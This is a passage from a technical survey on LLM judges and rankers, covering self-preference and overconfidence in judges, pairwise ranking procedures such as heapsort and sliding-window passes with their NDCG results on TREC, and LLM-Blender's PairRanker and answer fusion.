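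On coding problems the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-235B were slightly below 1. On instruction-following tasks the ratio was above 1 for all but one judge, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio on coding exaggerates its self-preference. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the coding criteria, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code, and dividing by a very small rate gives a large ratio. Its own failures are also, by definition, on tests it found hard, but Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty.

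They also found that self-preference was considerably stronger in pairwise comparison than in pointwise scoring or checking criteria one by one. They suggest that a judge recognises its own text more easily next to a competing answer. This is a disadvantage of pairwise comparison when the judge wrote one of the candidates.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most measured self-preference comes from uncertainty. A judge that cannot solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer about half the time just by guessing. Their control keeps the question and the competing answer but replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Only the extra support the judge gives its own wrong answer, compared with the other model's, counts as self-preference.

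On open-ended questions, Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers an average 43.5% chance of being better. It gave other models' inferior answers 20.6%, which leaves 22.9 points of self-preference. For Llama-3.1-8B on a reading test, the same subtraction reduced 33.5% to −7.6 points, so the judge favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, although their abstract uses that figure for a different quantity.

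The self-preference that remains after the correction may matter more for stronger judges. Among the Qwen2.5 models on open-ended questions, the three smallest showed none, while the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points of it. Three other language models voted on which answers were inferior in that test, so some of those labels may be wrong. The correction may also subtract too much, because if the substitute answer contains the same mistake as the judge's own, any preference for that mistake cancels out.

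Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarises the two main accounts. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that judges better at recognising their own text favoured it more, which suggests that recognition drives the preference. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) attributed it to familiarity, with judges favouring text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If familiarity is the cause, hiding the author's name would not help.

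A judge that scores its own answers strictly can still rank them above most others. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical answers. The GPT judge Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than a comparison with other judges would predict, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competitors. Part of that high ranking was deserved, because Terra's answers were the second best overall. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores but ranked its answers above only 30.2% of competitors.

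### Post-training that rewards assurance

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer assured replies, the model may learn to sound more certain than it should. Michael and colleagues suggest this is one reason models answering questions reported 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. They didn't test this explanation, and they also attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of the questions.

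Comparing one model before and after post-training gives better evidence. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, cited in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), found that the model was less well calibrated after post-training. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of people's preference for confident answers from the rest of post-training, and it concerns answering questions rather than judging answers. For judges, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that post-trained models did not necessarily show more self-preference than the pre-trained models they came from. Post-training is therefore a plausible cause of overconfidence but a weak explanation for judges favouring their own answers.

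### Reasoning before the verdict

Many prompts ask a judge to reason before it gives a mark. The 2025 study of judgment distributions by Wang and colleagues tested how this affects the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible mark. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 40% chance of an 8, 30% of a 7 and 30% of a 4, and gives another a 90% chance of an 8 and 10% of a 7. The most likely mark is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 6.5 and 7.9, which reflect the judge's uncertainty about the first answer. Across four judges and several prompts and datasets, the average was more accurate than the most likely mark in 92 of 120 comparisons.

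When a judge reasons before giving a mark, its probabilities show less of this doubt. It writes out one line of argument and bases its mark on that, so the probabilities no longer reflect the other conclusions it could have reached. With marks rescaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution for single answers fell from 0.103 to 0.039 when it reasoned first. When it chose between two answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

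Judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 tests that used the average mark. Removing the reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with the average mark, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely mark. Using the average helps more when the judge's probabilities remain more spread out across the possible marks.

This experiment isolates its cause better than most because the researchers changed only whether the judge reasoned first. It explains why judges are too certain but not why they mark generously, since it doesn't show that reasoning raises marks. Wang and colleagues also tried lowering each average according to how far the mark might fall below it. That helped slightly, raising Llama from 79.3% to 79.9% and GPT-4o from 88.0% to 88.4%.

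Reasoning sometimes helps. Small judges often needed it to choose between two answers. On one dataset, Prometheus-2-7B was right 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without. In Ding's study, reasoning raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on difficult science questions by about 7 points and lowered its ECE from 30 to 22. But *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer reasoning reduced accuracy while confidence stayed high. The effect evidently depends on the task and on how much reasoning the model does.

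Even when a judge reasons before giving a verdict, users can keep some of its uncertainty when they combine results from the two orders of a pair of answers. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B reason and then choose the first answer, the second or a tie. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities first and then took the most likely verdict. When the verdicts from the two orders conflict, one preference is often stronger than the other, and the probabilities preserve that difference.

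### When agreement reflects a shared error

Asking a model repeatedly, or asking several models, helps check a doubtful verdict only if their errors differ. Ding tested this with 53 people in a graduate computer science course, who sampled GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question, for 265,000 samples in all. The questions were multiple-choice science problems from GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics problems from AIME.

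On the same set of science questions, GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's (89% against 82% on average), but GPT-4.1's majority answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement was positively but weakly correlated with correctness in every model and test.

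Many of the errors recurred across runners, even though their prompts differed. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who tried them. Some of those questions may have faulty answer keys. On others, the order of the options may explain why the runners got the same result. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and the content of its majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of them.

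Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to investigate how so many samples could agree on a wrong answer. They estimated how likely a model was to give each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent samples with those probabilities. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in GPT-4.1's wrong science results and 59% to 78% in mathematics. For five open-weight models, it reproduced almost all of the agreement. A stable tendency to give one wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most of the agreement, though the analysis doesn't show what causes that tendency.

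When a model favors a wrong answer, taking more samples makes that answer look more certain. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the most common answer among 50 samples is wrong about 99% of the time, compared with 70% for a single sample.

Different models can be drawn to the same wrong answers. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, compared with about five expected from each model's general habits. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar (ten of 15), but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 (six of 12) could be chance, and all three comparisons rest on a small number of questions.

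The same problem limits panels of judges. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time. If they always make the same errors, a unanimous verdict is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge's. Ding tested models that answer questions, not judges, but a judge that tends toward the same wrong answer will probably prefer it in a comparison. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) also report in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that more self-consistent models are more prone to mistakes.

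### What an independent ranker would change

An independent ranker has no answers of its own to favour. This matters most in pairwise comparison, where Pombal and colleagues found the strongest self-preference. Using an independent ranker also avoids the extra confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when an answer appeared as the model's own reply. The ranker should come from a different model family, since Pombal and colleagues found that judges also favour answers from related models. If judges prefer familiar text in general, even an unrelated ranker may show some of this bias.

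Using a separate ranker does not remove the other causes. The ranker still lacks a reference answer, has usually had similar post-training, and may respond to the same surface cues and favor the same wrong answers. With any judge, users can choose whether to have it reason before its verdict, and whether to read only its most likely verdict or the whole distribution over verdicts.

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia et al., 2025) shows mathematically why excluding a judge's own answers helps when researchers use its marks over many questions to rank models. Suppose a pass-or-fail judge passes 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time gets a 75% pass rate, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 81%. Both rates are too high, but they rank the models correctly. Now suppose the weaker model is the judge and passes 80% of its own wrong answers.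 Its pass rate rises to 85%, ranking it above the better model.

Vossler and colleagues prove that when a judge can give only two marks, the true order of the models is recoverable if the judge treats all models alike and is less likely to fail a correct answer than a wrong one. With three or more marks, the order may not be recoverable even with unlimited data. If one model gets mostly middle marks and another gets a mix of high and low ones, which model is better depends on which answers the judge tends to wrongly give middle marks, and that can't be determined from the marks alone.

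## Ranking documents two at a time: all pairs, sorting and the sliding window

A ranker can compare candidates two at a time instead of scoring each one, but this takes far more calls to the model. Much of the work on reducing the number of calls comes from search research and starts from a method called Pairwise Ranking Prompting. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, used it to reorder search results by comparing every pair, by heapsort or by sliding-window passes.

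The main models, FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2, are open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, now only of historical interest. The number of model calls each procedure needs depends much more on the length of the list than on the model, so that comparison still holds. For each query, a fast word-matching formula called BM25 first picked 100 passages, and the language model then reordered them.

### Why comparison needs no calibrated scores

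A pointwise ranker reads one passage and answers whether it is relevant to the query. In one common version, the score comes from the probability of the reply:

score = 1 + p(Yes) if the model answers Yes, or 1 − p(No) if it answers No

A Yes with 90% probability scores 1.9, and a No with 90% probability scores 0.1. Sorting by these scores assumes that a passage with 1.9 is more relevant than one with 1.8, though the model never compared the two. Qin and colleagues argue that this requires calibrated probabilities, which are very hard to get from language models. They add that ranking shouldn't need them, because only relative order matters, and the model can be asked directly which of two passages is more relevant. Comparison also works with commercial models that return text but no probabilities.

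The argument is right about comparison but not quite right about scoring. As explained earlier, calibrated scores can fail to separate good candidates from bad ones, and uniformly inflated scores can still rank candidates perfectly. A pointwise ranking goes wrong when the error varies from passage to passage, as when repeated query words raise the score of one irrelevant passage. Comparison may not remove that error, since the same repeated words may help the passage win its comparisons.

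### A single comparison

The prompt contains the query, the question "which of the following two passages is more relevant to the query", passages A and B, and an instruction to output one of the two labels. In one published example, the query is "what the best way to get clothes white". BM25 had ranked a passage about white taxis in Puerto Rico 50th and one about keeping white clothes from yellowing 66th. FLAN-UL2 chose the passage about clothes with a probability of about 99.7%.

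Qin and colleagues use the common safeguard against position bias, asking about each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as a tie. The method uses the probabilities only to pick the more likely label, so a win at 51% counts as much as a win at 99%. Overconfidence therefore does no harm when the right passage wins, but the method also discards any useful information about the model's uncertainty.

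### All pairs

The simplest procedure compares every passage with every other and counts the results:

score of a passage = number of passages it beats + ½ × number of passages it ties with

If passage A beats B and D and ties with C, it scores 2.5. When two passages have the same score, the one that BM25 ranked higher goes first.

For N passages there are N(N−1)/2 pairs. A single query with 100 passages needs 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. Doubling the list to 200 passages roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to 19,900. No comparison depends on the result of another, so a user with enough hardware can run them all at once. A single wrong verdict also has little effect. In a list of 100, the better passage loses at most one of its 99 possible points.

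### Heapsort

Sorting algorithms need fewer comparisons because they infer some results from others. Heapsort arranges the passages in a tree, with one at the top, two below it, four below those, and so on. Each passage beats the two directly below it, so the best passage is at the top. The algorithm removes that passage, replaces it with one from the bottom, and moves the replacement down until it beats both passages directly below it. The second-best passage is then at the top.

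Each level that a passage sinks takes two comparisons, one between the two passages below it and one between the winner and the sinking passage. A tree of 100 passages has six steps from top to bottom, so each removal takes at most 12 comparisons. A user who wants only the top ten can stop after ten removals. The saving depends on transitivity, because if A beats B and B beats C, heapsort may never compare A with C.

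### The sliding window

A sliding-window pass starts at the bottom of the list. It compares the last two passages, swaps them if the lower one wins, moves up one place and repeats this until it reaches the top. Suppose that BM25 has ranked four passages A, B, C, D, while the model's order of preference is D, B, A, C. The first pass has three steps:

1. Compare C and D. D wins, so the list becomes A, B, D, C.
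2. Compare B and D. D wins, so the list becomes A, D, B, C.
3. Compare A and D. D wins, so the list becomes D, A, B, C.

The best passage, D, has moved from last place to first in one pass, so the second pass can skip it. The second pass compares B with C and keeps their order, then compares A with B and swaps them, so the list becomes D, B, A, C. A third pass compares A with C and changes nothing. The total is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 comparisons, which is the number of pairs among four passages.

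Sorting a whole list with the sliding window takes as many comparisons as judging all pairs, whatever the list's length, when each pass skips the places already settled. With 100 passages, the 99 passes take 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 comparisons. The window therefore saves comparisons only when the user wants just the top few places, because K passes are enough to settle the top K. Ten full passes take at most 990 comparisons, or 945 if each skips the settled places. A single pass takes 99 and is enough to pick one winner.

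Repeated passes of this kind are called bubble sort, and two later studies counted the comparisons that bubble sort and heapsort used in practice. Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-RankFusion*, fully sorted lists of 100, which took an average of 973 comparisons with heapsort and 3,574 with bubble sort. Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025), in *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, looked only for the top ten. With FLAN-T5-XL, heapsort took 242 comparisons and bubble sort 888. Both bubble-sort averages are below the theoretical totals, probably because the programs stopped early when a pass made no swaps.

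| Procedure for 100 passages | Comparisons | Calls in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Heapsort, complete order | about 973 | about 1,950 |
| Heapsort, top ten | about 242 | about 480 |
| Ten full window passes | at most 990 | at most 1,980 |
| Ten passes, skipping settled places | at most 945 | at most 1,890 |
| One window pass | 99 | 198 |

### Results on TREC

Qin and colleagues tested the procedures on the same 2019 and 2020 TREC tracks that Yu and colleagues used, with 43 and 54 queries. They measured quality by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. It divides each passage's grade by a number that grows slowly with its position, adds up the results, and compares the sum with that of the best possible order:

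DCG@k = sum over positions i from 1 to k of (grade at position i) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible order)

If three passages have grades 3, 0 and 2 in that order, the sum is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. The best order (3, 2, 0) gives 4.26, so the NDCG is 0.94, usually written as 94. Putting the irrelevant passage first (0, 3, 2) lowers it to 68. NDCG@10 covers only the first ten places.

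| Ranking method | NDCG@10, 2019 | NDCG@10, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 order, unchanged | 50.58 | 47.96 |
| FLAN-UL2, better pointwise method | 64.61 | 65.39 |
| FLAN-UL2, all pairs | 72.42 | 70.68 |
| FLAN-UL2, heapsort | 71.88 | 69.43 |
| FLAN-UL2, ten window passes | 72.65 | 70.46 |
| GPT-4, many passages per prompt | 75.59 | 70.56 |

With the same model, comparing all pairs scored 5 to 8 points higher than scoring passages one at a time. This supports comparing passages, although all pairs used 99 times as many calls. Ten window passes used about a fifth as many calls as all pairs and scored about the same. Their 0.23-point lead in 2019 is too small to be meaningful over 43 queries. With the two smaller FLAN-T5 models, all pairs scored 1 to 3 points higher than ten passes in both years.

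On seven datasets from BEIR, a collection of search tests in different fields, ten sliding-window passes with FLAN-UL2 averaged 53.55, and comparing all pairs averaged 52.78. That lead comes from one dataset, Touché, where BM25's original order scored 44.22, ten passes scored 37.89 and all pairs scored 29.71. Without Touché, all pairs leads by 56.6 to 56.2. Sliding-window passes keep more of the original order, which helps when that order is better than the model's.

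More passes improve the lower places but not the first. On the 2019 queries, NDCG@1, which counts only first place, was 78.29 after one pass and after ten. NDCG@10 rose from 57.58 after one pass to 61.52 after two, 64.60 after three and 72.65 after ten. A single pass from top to bottom reached an NDCG@10 of only 54.10, because it moves the worst passage down and lifts any other passage by at most one place.

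### Starting from a reversed list

Qin and colleagues reversed BM25's list to test how much the starting order matters. On the 2019 queries, comparing all pairs scored 72.40, almost the same as before. The score for ten sliding-window passes fell from 72.65 to 64.84, and the score for one pass fell from 57.58 to 26.04.

A single pass was bound to suffer because it settles only first place and leaves the rest of the top ten mostly unchanged, which here meant full of passages that BM25 had ranked last. If the model's verdicts were consistent and had no ties, ten passes would bring the same ten passages to the top from any starting order, so the loss of nearly eight points after ten passes must come from ties and inconsistent verdicts. They affected even first place, where NDCG@1 fell from 78.29 to 71.32.

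Ties do harm because a passage has to win a comparison in both orders to move up. If a good passage is compared with a mediocre one above it and the two verdicts conflict, the good passage stays below and the mediocre one continues upwards. A tie therefore usually preserves a sensible order if the list starts in BM25's order, but a bad one if the list starts reversed. Ties are common. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) found that swapping the passages reversed the preference on 20.6% of pairs, and the small judges described earlier reversed theirs on 30% to 45%.

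### Cycles and other inconsistent verdicts

Suppose the ranker prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the list starts as A, B, C, a window pass compares B with C and then A with B, makes no swaps, and leaves A on top. A pass also makes no swaps if the list starts as B, C, A, which leaves B on top, or as C, A, B, which leaves C on top. The starting order decides the winner, and the final ranking doesn't reveal the cycle. Comparing all pairs gives each document one win, which shows that the three are tied.

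Zeng and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies by having seven models compare all pairs of 100 passages for each 2019 query. Of the 161,700 possible groups of three passages, an average of about 4,200 to 9,700 per query were inconsistent, depending on the model. Very few of these were cycles like the one above. GPT-4 had about 79 per query and Llama-3-70B about 10.

Between 82% and 96% of the inconsistent groups consisted of two ties and one win, for example when A ties with B, B ties with C, but C beats A. This pattern need not be a contradiction, because two differences that are too small for the model to detect separately may add up to one that it can detect. Zeng and colleagues also report that larger models are generally more consistent. Llama-3-70B did better than Llama-3-8B, but GPT-4 had more inconsistent groups than the much smaller Gemma-2-9B.

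Both kinds of inconsistency can affect sorting, and some algorithms are much more sensitive than others. When Zeng and colleagues reversed the starting list, bubble sort lost 4 to 25 points of NDCG@10, depending on the model. Mixtral-8x7B fell from 65.06 to 39.86 and GPT-4 from 72.04 to 67.72. Heapsort lost at most about 3 points with any model. This is probably because a passage at the bottom of a heap is only six steps from the top, while in bubble sort the last passage has to win 99 comparisons in a row to reach first place in one pass. The researchers reversed the list to make it hard for bubble sort, so a different order may be hard for heapsort.

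To avoid ties, they average the model's preferences in the two orders, as Badshah and colleagues do, but with log-odds instead of probabilities. If the model favours passage A by 3 when A comes first and favours B by 1 when B comes first, A's average is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, so A wins what would have been a tie. They also add a worked example to the prompt, in which the same passage wins in both orders. With both changes, bubble sort from BM25's order improved for all seven models, by 1.5 to 6.1 points. The worked example alone made results slightly worse for two of the models.

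Averaging also seems to recover most of the score lost when the list is reversed. Llama-3-8B with bubble sort originally scored 41.51 on the reversed list, then 68.71 in a later test. Zeng and colleagues don't give the settings for the later test, but the uncorrected method could hardly have produced that score. If the corrected method did, ties caused most of the original loss, because averaging leaves almost no ties but can't prevent cycles.

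They also combined the rankings of six models, which raised the 2019 NDCG@10 with heapsort to 75.01, from 74.17 for the best single model. They write that combining consistently made the rankings more stable across ten random starting orders, but with bubble sort on the 2020 data, both ways of combining gave results that varied more than those of five of the six individual models.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which concerns decisions about priority in social services, cites earlier work in which intransitive verdicts were more common between items of similar quality. The finding also applies to candidate answers, since several answers from one model to the same question are likely to be closer in quality than the top 100 search results, which range from perfect matches to irrelevant passages. Candidate answers also usually lack a useful starting order like BM25's, so window passes lose some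 of their advantage.

### Fewer calls for the same comparisons

Bubble sort often compares the same two passages again on a later pass. If a list is already in order, every later pass repeats comparisons from the first. A program can store each verdict and reuse it instead of calling the model again. Wisznia and colleagues found that this cut bubble sort's calls from 888 to 545 without changing the ranking. Storing verdicts doesn't help heapsort, which they say never repeats a comparison.

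*X-CoT* (Pulakurthi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) saved more calls by storing verdicts in a system that searches for videos matching a written description. A faster model first picks 20 videos, and a language model then compares neighbours in up to ten passes. Each pass has 19 comparisons, so the maximum is 190, although the paper gives 200. There are also 190 pairs among 20 videos, so ten full passes without stored verdicts would take as many calls as judging every pair. With stored verdicts, the system needed about 30 to 40 calls on average. The initial order was already good, so the passes made few swaps and produced few new pairs of neighbours.

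Unlike Qin's window, X-CoT's moves from top to bottom, so a video can rise by at most one place per pass. The system partly makes up for this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts and sorting the videos by estimated strength. On one dataset, the right video came first for 25.2% of descriptions before any comparisons, 29.3% after the passes and 29.7% after the Bradley–Terry step. Asking the model to rank all 20 videos at once instead lowered the figure to 22.3%. The published procedure does not repeat each comparison in the other order, which saves model calls but leaves position bias uncorrected.

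Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues propose asking about each pair only once, with the two passages in random order. A judge that favours whichever passage comes first then helps each passage equally often, so its bias becomes random noise. Asking once matters most when the number of calls is limited. With 300 calls, heapsort scored 23.04 using two calls per pair and 68.50 using one. Two calls per pair allow only 150 comparisons, fewer than heapsort needs to find the top ten, and the unfinished sort was far worse than BM25's order (49.27). With 500 calls, heapsort reached 68.21 using two calls per pair. At 300 calls, switching from two calls per pair to one raised bubble sort's score from 56.42 to 61.95, while a method that chooses its pairs based on earlier results scored 66.09 even with two calls per pair.

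Running comparisons in parallel reduces waiting time but not their number. Quicksort suits this because it compares many passages with a single one, called the pivot, and none of those comparisons depends on another. In Wisznia's tests, quicksort with batches of 128 comparisons was 5.5 times faster than heapsort, with similar quality. But the study counts each batch as one call, so a user who pays for each word the model reads would not save money in the same proportion. Window passes are harder to run in parallel because each comparison depends on which passage won the last one.

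### Windows that hold many passages

In search research, "sliding window" often refers instead to a listwise method, in which a ranker reads many passages in one prompt and returns all their labels in order. In *RankLLM*, Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a common setting in which the window holds 20 passages and moves up ten places at a time. For 100 passages, the model first orders numbers 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on up to 1 to 20, which takes nine calls. They point out that bubble sort is the special case with a window of two and a step of one. A pass of the larger window can carry ten passages to the top, compared with only one for a bubble sort pass.

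Listwise ranking needs far fewer calls but is harder for the model. Qin and colleagues found that FLAN-UL2's listwise replies were mostly unusable, while only about 0.02% of replies to the pairwise prompt had the wrong format. GPT-3.5's listwise ranking score fell from 65.80 to 32.77 when they reversed the starting list. They attribute this sensitivity to failed replies, because the program falls back on the starting order when a reply fails.

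Later models vary widely in how well they follow the listwise format. In Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' tests, 23% to 63% of GPT-4o-mini's replies were well formed, depending on the prompt. The figure was 97% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 99.9% for RankZephyr, a model trained for this task. The team's program removes repeated labels and adds missing ones at the end. With those repairs, GPT-4o-mini still scored between 71 and 73 on the 2019 queries.

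Models that can read long texts can rank a whole list without a window. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Sliding Windows Are Not the End*, put all 100 passages in one prompt. GPT-4o did almost as well this way as with windows of 20 on the 2019 queries (73.94 against 74.78) and slightly better on the 2020 ones. Mistral-7B did much worse, scoring 45.33 on the 2019 queries against 62.55 with windows. But after training on rankings produced by GPT-4o-mini, a version of Mistral that read the whole list scored 73.17, against 69.08 for one that used windows.

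A ranking method that makes fewer calls can still use more tokens, the word-pieces a model reads and writes. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shows the model every remaining passage, asks for the best and the worst, removes both and repeats. This ranks 100 passages in 50 calls, while a heapsort that compares three passages at a time took 123 calls to find the top ten. But the 50 long prompts used about 255,000 tokens, and the 123 short ones used about 69,000. Across nine open models, the average NDCG@10 was also lower with the long prompts, at 62.7 against 66.7. The long prompts did produce a complete ranking, which the heapsort didn't attempt.

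A prompt with several passages can also replace many pairwise comparisons. Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela (2026), in *BlitzRank*, illustrate this with a puzzle about finding the three fastest of 25 horses when only five can race at once. Each race gives the order of five horses, which settles ten pairs, and results from different races combine, so seven races are enough. BlitzRank applies the same reasoning to passages, and it matched the quality of pairwise ranking with a seventh of the tokens. When the verdicts form a cycle, it treats the passages in the cycle as tied. But many of its results are inferred rather than tested. If A beat B and B beat C, it can rank A above C even when the model would have preferred C in a direct comparison.

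## A separate ranker choosing among several models' answers

A search engine needs a whole page of results in order, but a system with several answers to one question usually needs only the best one. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built an early system for this, *LLM-BLENDER*. They collected answers from 11 open-weight chatbots, including Vicuna, Alpaca and Open Assistant, and trained a separate model called PairRanker to choose among them. They used several chatbots because none was best at everything. On 5,000 test instructions, Vicuna came first more often than any other model, but only 21% of the time.

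### How PairRanker compares two answers

PairRanker builds on DeBERTa, a model with about 400 million parameters that doesn't generate text, so none of the answers it ranks are its own. It reads the instruction and two answers as one sequence and gives each answer a score. The difference between the scores is its confidence that the first answer is better. Older rankers such as SummaReranker and SimCLS read one answer at a time, so they can't compare the wording of two answers.

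Training requires pairs of answers with a known winner, which Jiang and colleagues determined without human judges. Every instruction in their dataset, MixInstruct, has a reference answer, and the winner is the answer closer to it according to BARTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. They used 100,000 of the 110,000 instructions for training, and five of the 55 possible pairs per instruction were enough. They also shuffled the order of the answers so that the ranker would learn to pick the same winner in either order. In tests on older tasks such as summarisation, it did so more than 90% of the time.

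The paper gives this training loss for a pair of answers A and B:

loss = −z_A log σ(s_A) − z_B log σ(s_B)

Here s is an answer's score, σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for the better answer and 0 for the worse. In the printed formula, the worse answer adds nothing to the loss, so a model could minimise the loss by giving every answer a very high score. The appendix calls the loss binary cross-entropy, which also penalises a high score for the worse answer, so the printed formula probably omits that term.

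The choice of reference answers matters more. ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote about 93% of them, and people wrote the rest. PairRanker therefore learned to prefer answers that resemble those of OpenAI's models, and an answer can resemble them without being good.

### Three ways to pick a winner

Eleven answers make 55 pairs, which require 110 calls to the ranker if it reads each pair in both orders. Jiang and colleagues put the results in a matrix and pick a winner in one of two ways. MaxWins counts each answer's wins. MaxLogits, their default, adds up the margins by which an answer wins and subtracts those by which it loses.

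Suppose answer A beats B and C by 0.1 each, while B beats C by 3. MaxWins picks A, which has two wins. MaxLogits sums the margins, which gives A 0.2 and B 2.9, so it picks B. MaxLogits uses the ranker's confidence, which helps if large margins are more reliable than small ones. If the ranker is overconfident, a single wrong verdict with a huge margin can decide the result.

The third way, a single bubble-sort run, does not fill in the matrix. It is one pass of the sliding window described earlier, but it starts at the top of a shuffled list and carries the better answer to the end. For 11 answers, it takes ten comparisons, or 20 calls.

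### Results, with and without fusion

To evaluate the choices, Jiang and colleagues showed ChatGPT the reference answer for each test instruction, had it compare every pair of candidate answers, and ranked the answers by number of wins.

| How the answer was chosen | Average rank (1 is best) | In the top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.14 | 29.05 |
| Always Vicuna | 4.13 | 52.88 |
| Always Open Assistant | 3.90 | 51.98 |
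| SummaReranker | 3.66 | 57.54 |
| SimCLS | 3.50 | 60.72 |
| PairRanker | 3.20 | 65.12 |
| PairRanker, then fusion | 3.01 | 68.59 |

PairRanker achieved 57% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 44% for always using Open Assistant. It also did better than picking the answer with the highest BARTScore, the measure that supplied its training labels. That method requires the reference answer and gave an average rank of 3.69. Perhaps BARTScore's errors are partly random, and a ranker trained on many pairs learns mostly the consistent part of BARTScore's rankings.

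PairRanker's choice was at least as good as Open Assistant's answer on 57.79% of instructions, compared with 64.77% for Vicuna alone. It is unclear why PairRanker did worse than Vicuna here despite its better average rank.

In the last step, fusion, a 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 called GenFuser reads the instruction and PairRanker's top three answers, then writes a new answer. Jiang and colleagues trained it to produce the reference answer. Fusion improved the average rank by only 0.19, but the share of answers at least as good as Open Assistant's rose to 77.72%. Fused answers scored 79.09 on BERTScore, another measure of similarity to the reference. Always choosing the best of the 11 original answers would have scored 77.67, so fusion can score higher than any ranker that chooses among them.

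Some of that gain may be stylistic, since GenFuser learned to write like the references. The main results don't include a version that fuses three random answers, so they don't show how much the ranking contributed to the fused answers. ChatGPT, which had written most of the references, graded the answers, and there was no human evaluation. Given what later studies found about self-preference, its grades probably favour answers that sound like ChatGPT.

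### Later rankers and fusers

The 11 chatbots date from 2023 or earlier, and current models are far better. The original PairRanker also read at most 128 tokens of each answer, roughly a hundred words. Its successor, PairRM, reads up to 412 and was trained on six sets of human preferences instead of BARTScore. According to LLM-Blender's model card, PairRM's choices matched people's in 59% of comparisons in one test of chatbot answers, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 34% for random choices.

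PairRM scored 49.0% on reasoning in *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that score or compare answers. Guessing would get 50%. A later pairwise ranker built on Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 94.7%, so PairRM's weakness on reasoning isn't inherent in comparing pairs.

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, credits LLM-Blender with pioneering selecting answers and then writing a new one from them. LLM-Blender's main practical drawback is that its ranker and fuser both need special training. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, avoid this training by using the models that wrote the answers as judges. Each of four small models reads the answers three at a time, in both orders, and scores them. The system returns the answer with the highest average score.

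Across four tests, these choices averaged 67.4%, compared with 62.7% for the best single model, Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the gain came from using the right model for each kind of task. Always using the best model for each test would have averaged 65.9%. On the harder of the two mathematics tests, the judges' choices were barely better than Qwen2.5-7B alone (69.5% against 69.3%).

Fusion can also work without ranking. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) give all the candidates to one large model and ask it to combine their strengths. They argue that a fuser can compare the answers best when it has them all at once. Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, generated five candidates and then fused them. In nine of 11 languages, the fused answers beat the candidates chosen by a trained scorer. In translation into German, Russian and Chinese, the fused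 text scored higher than the best of the five candidates.

However, the fuser has to be large. With models of 4 billion parameters, scoring the candidates and picking one worked better than fusing them. Results in mathematics were mixed, which makes sense because two conflicting numerical answers can't be usefully combined. A ranker is still useful when one answer is right and the others are wrong.

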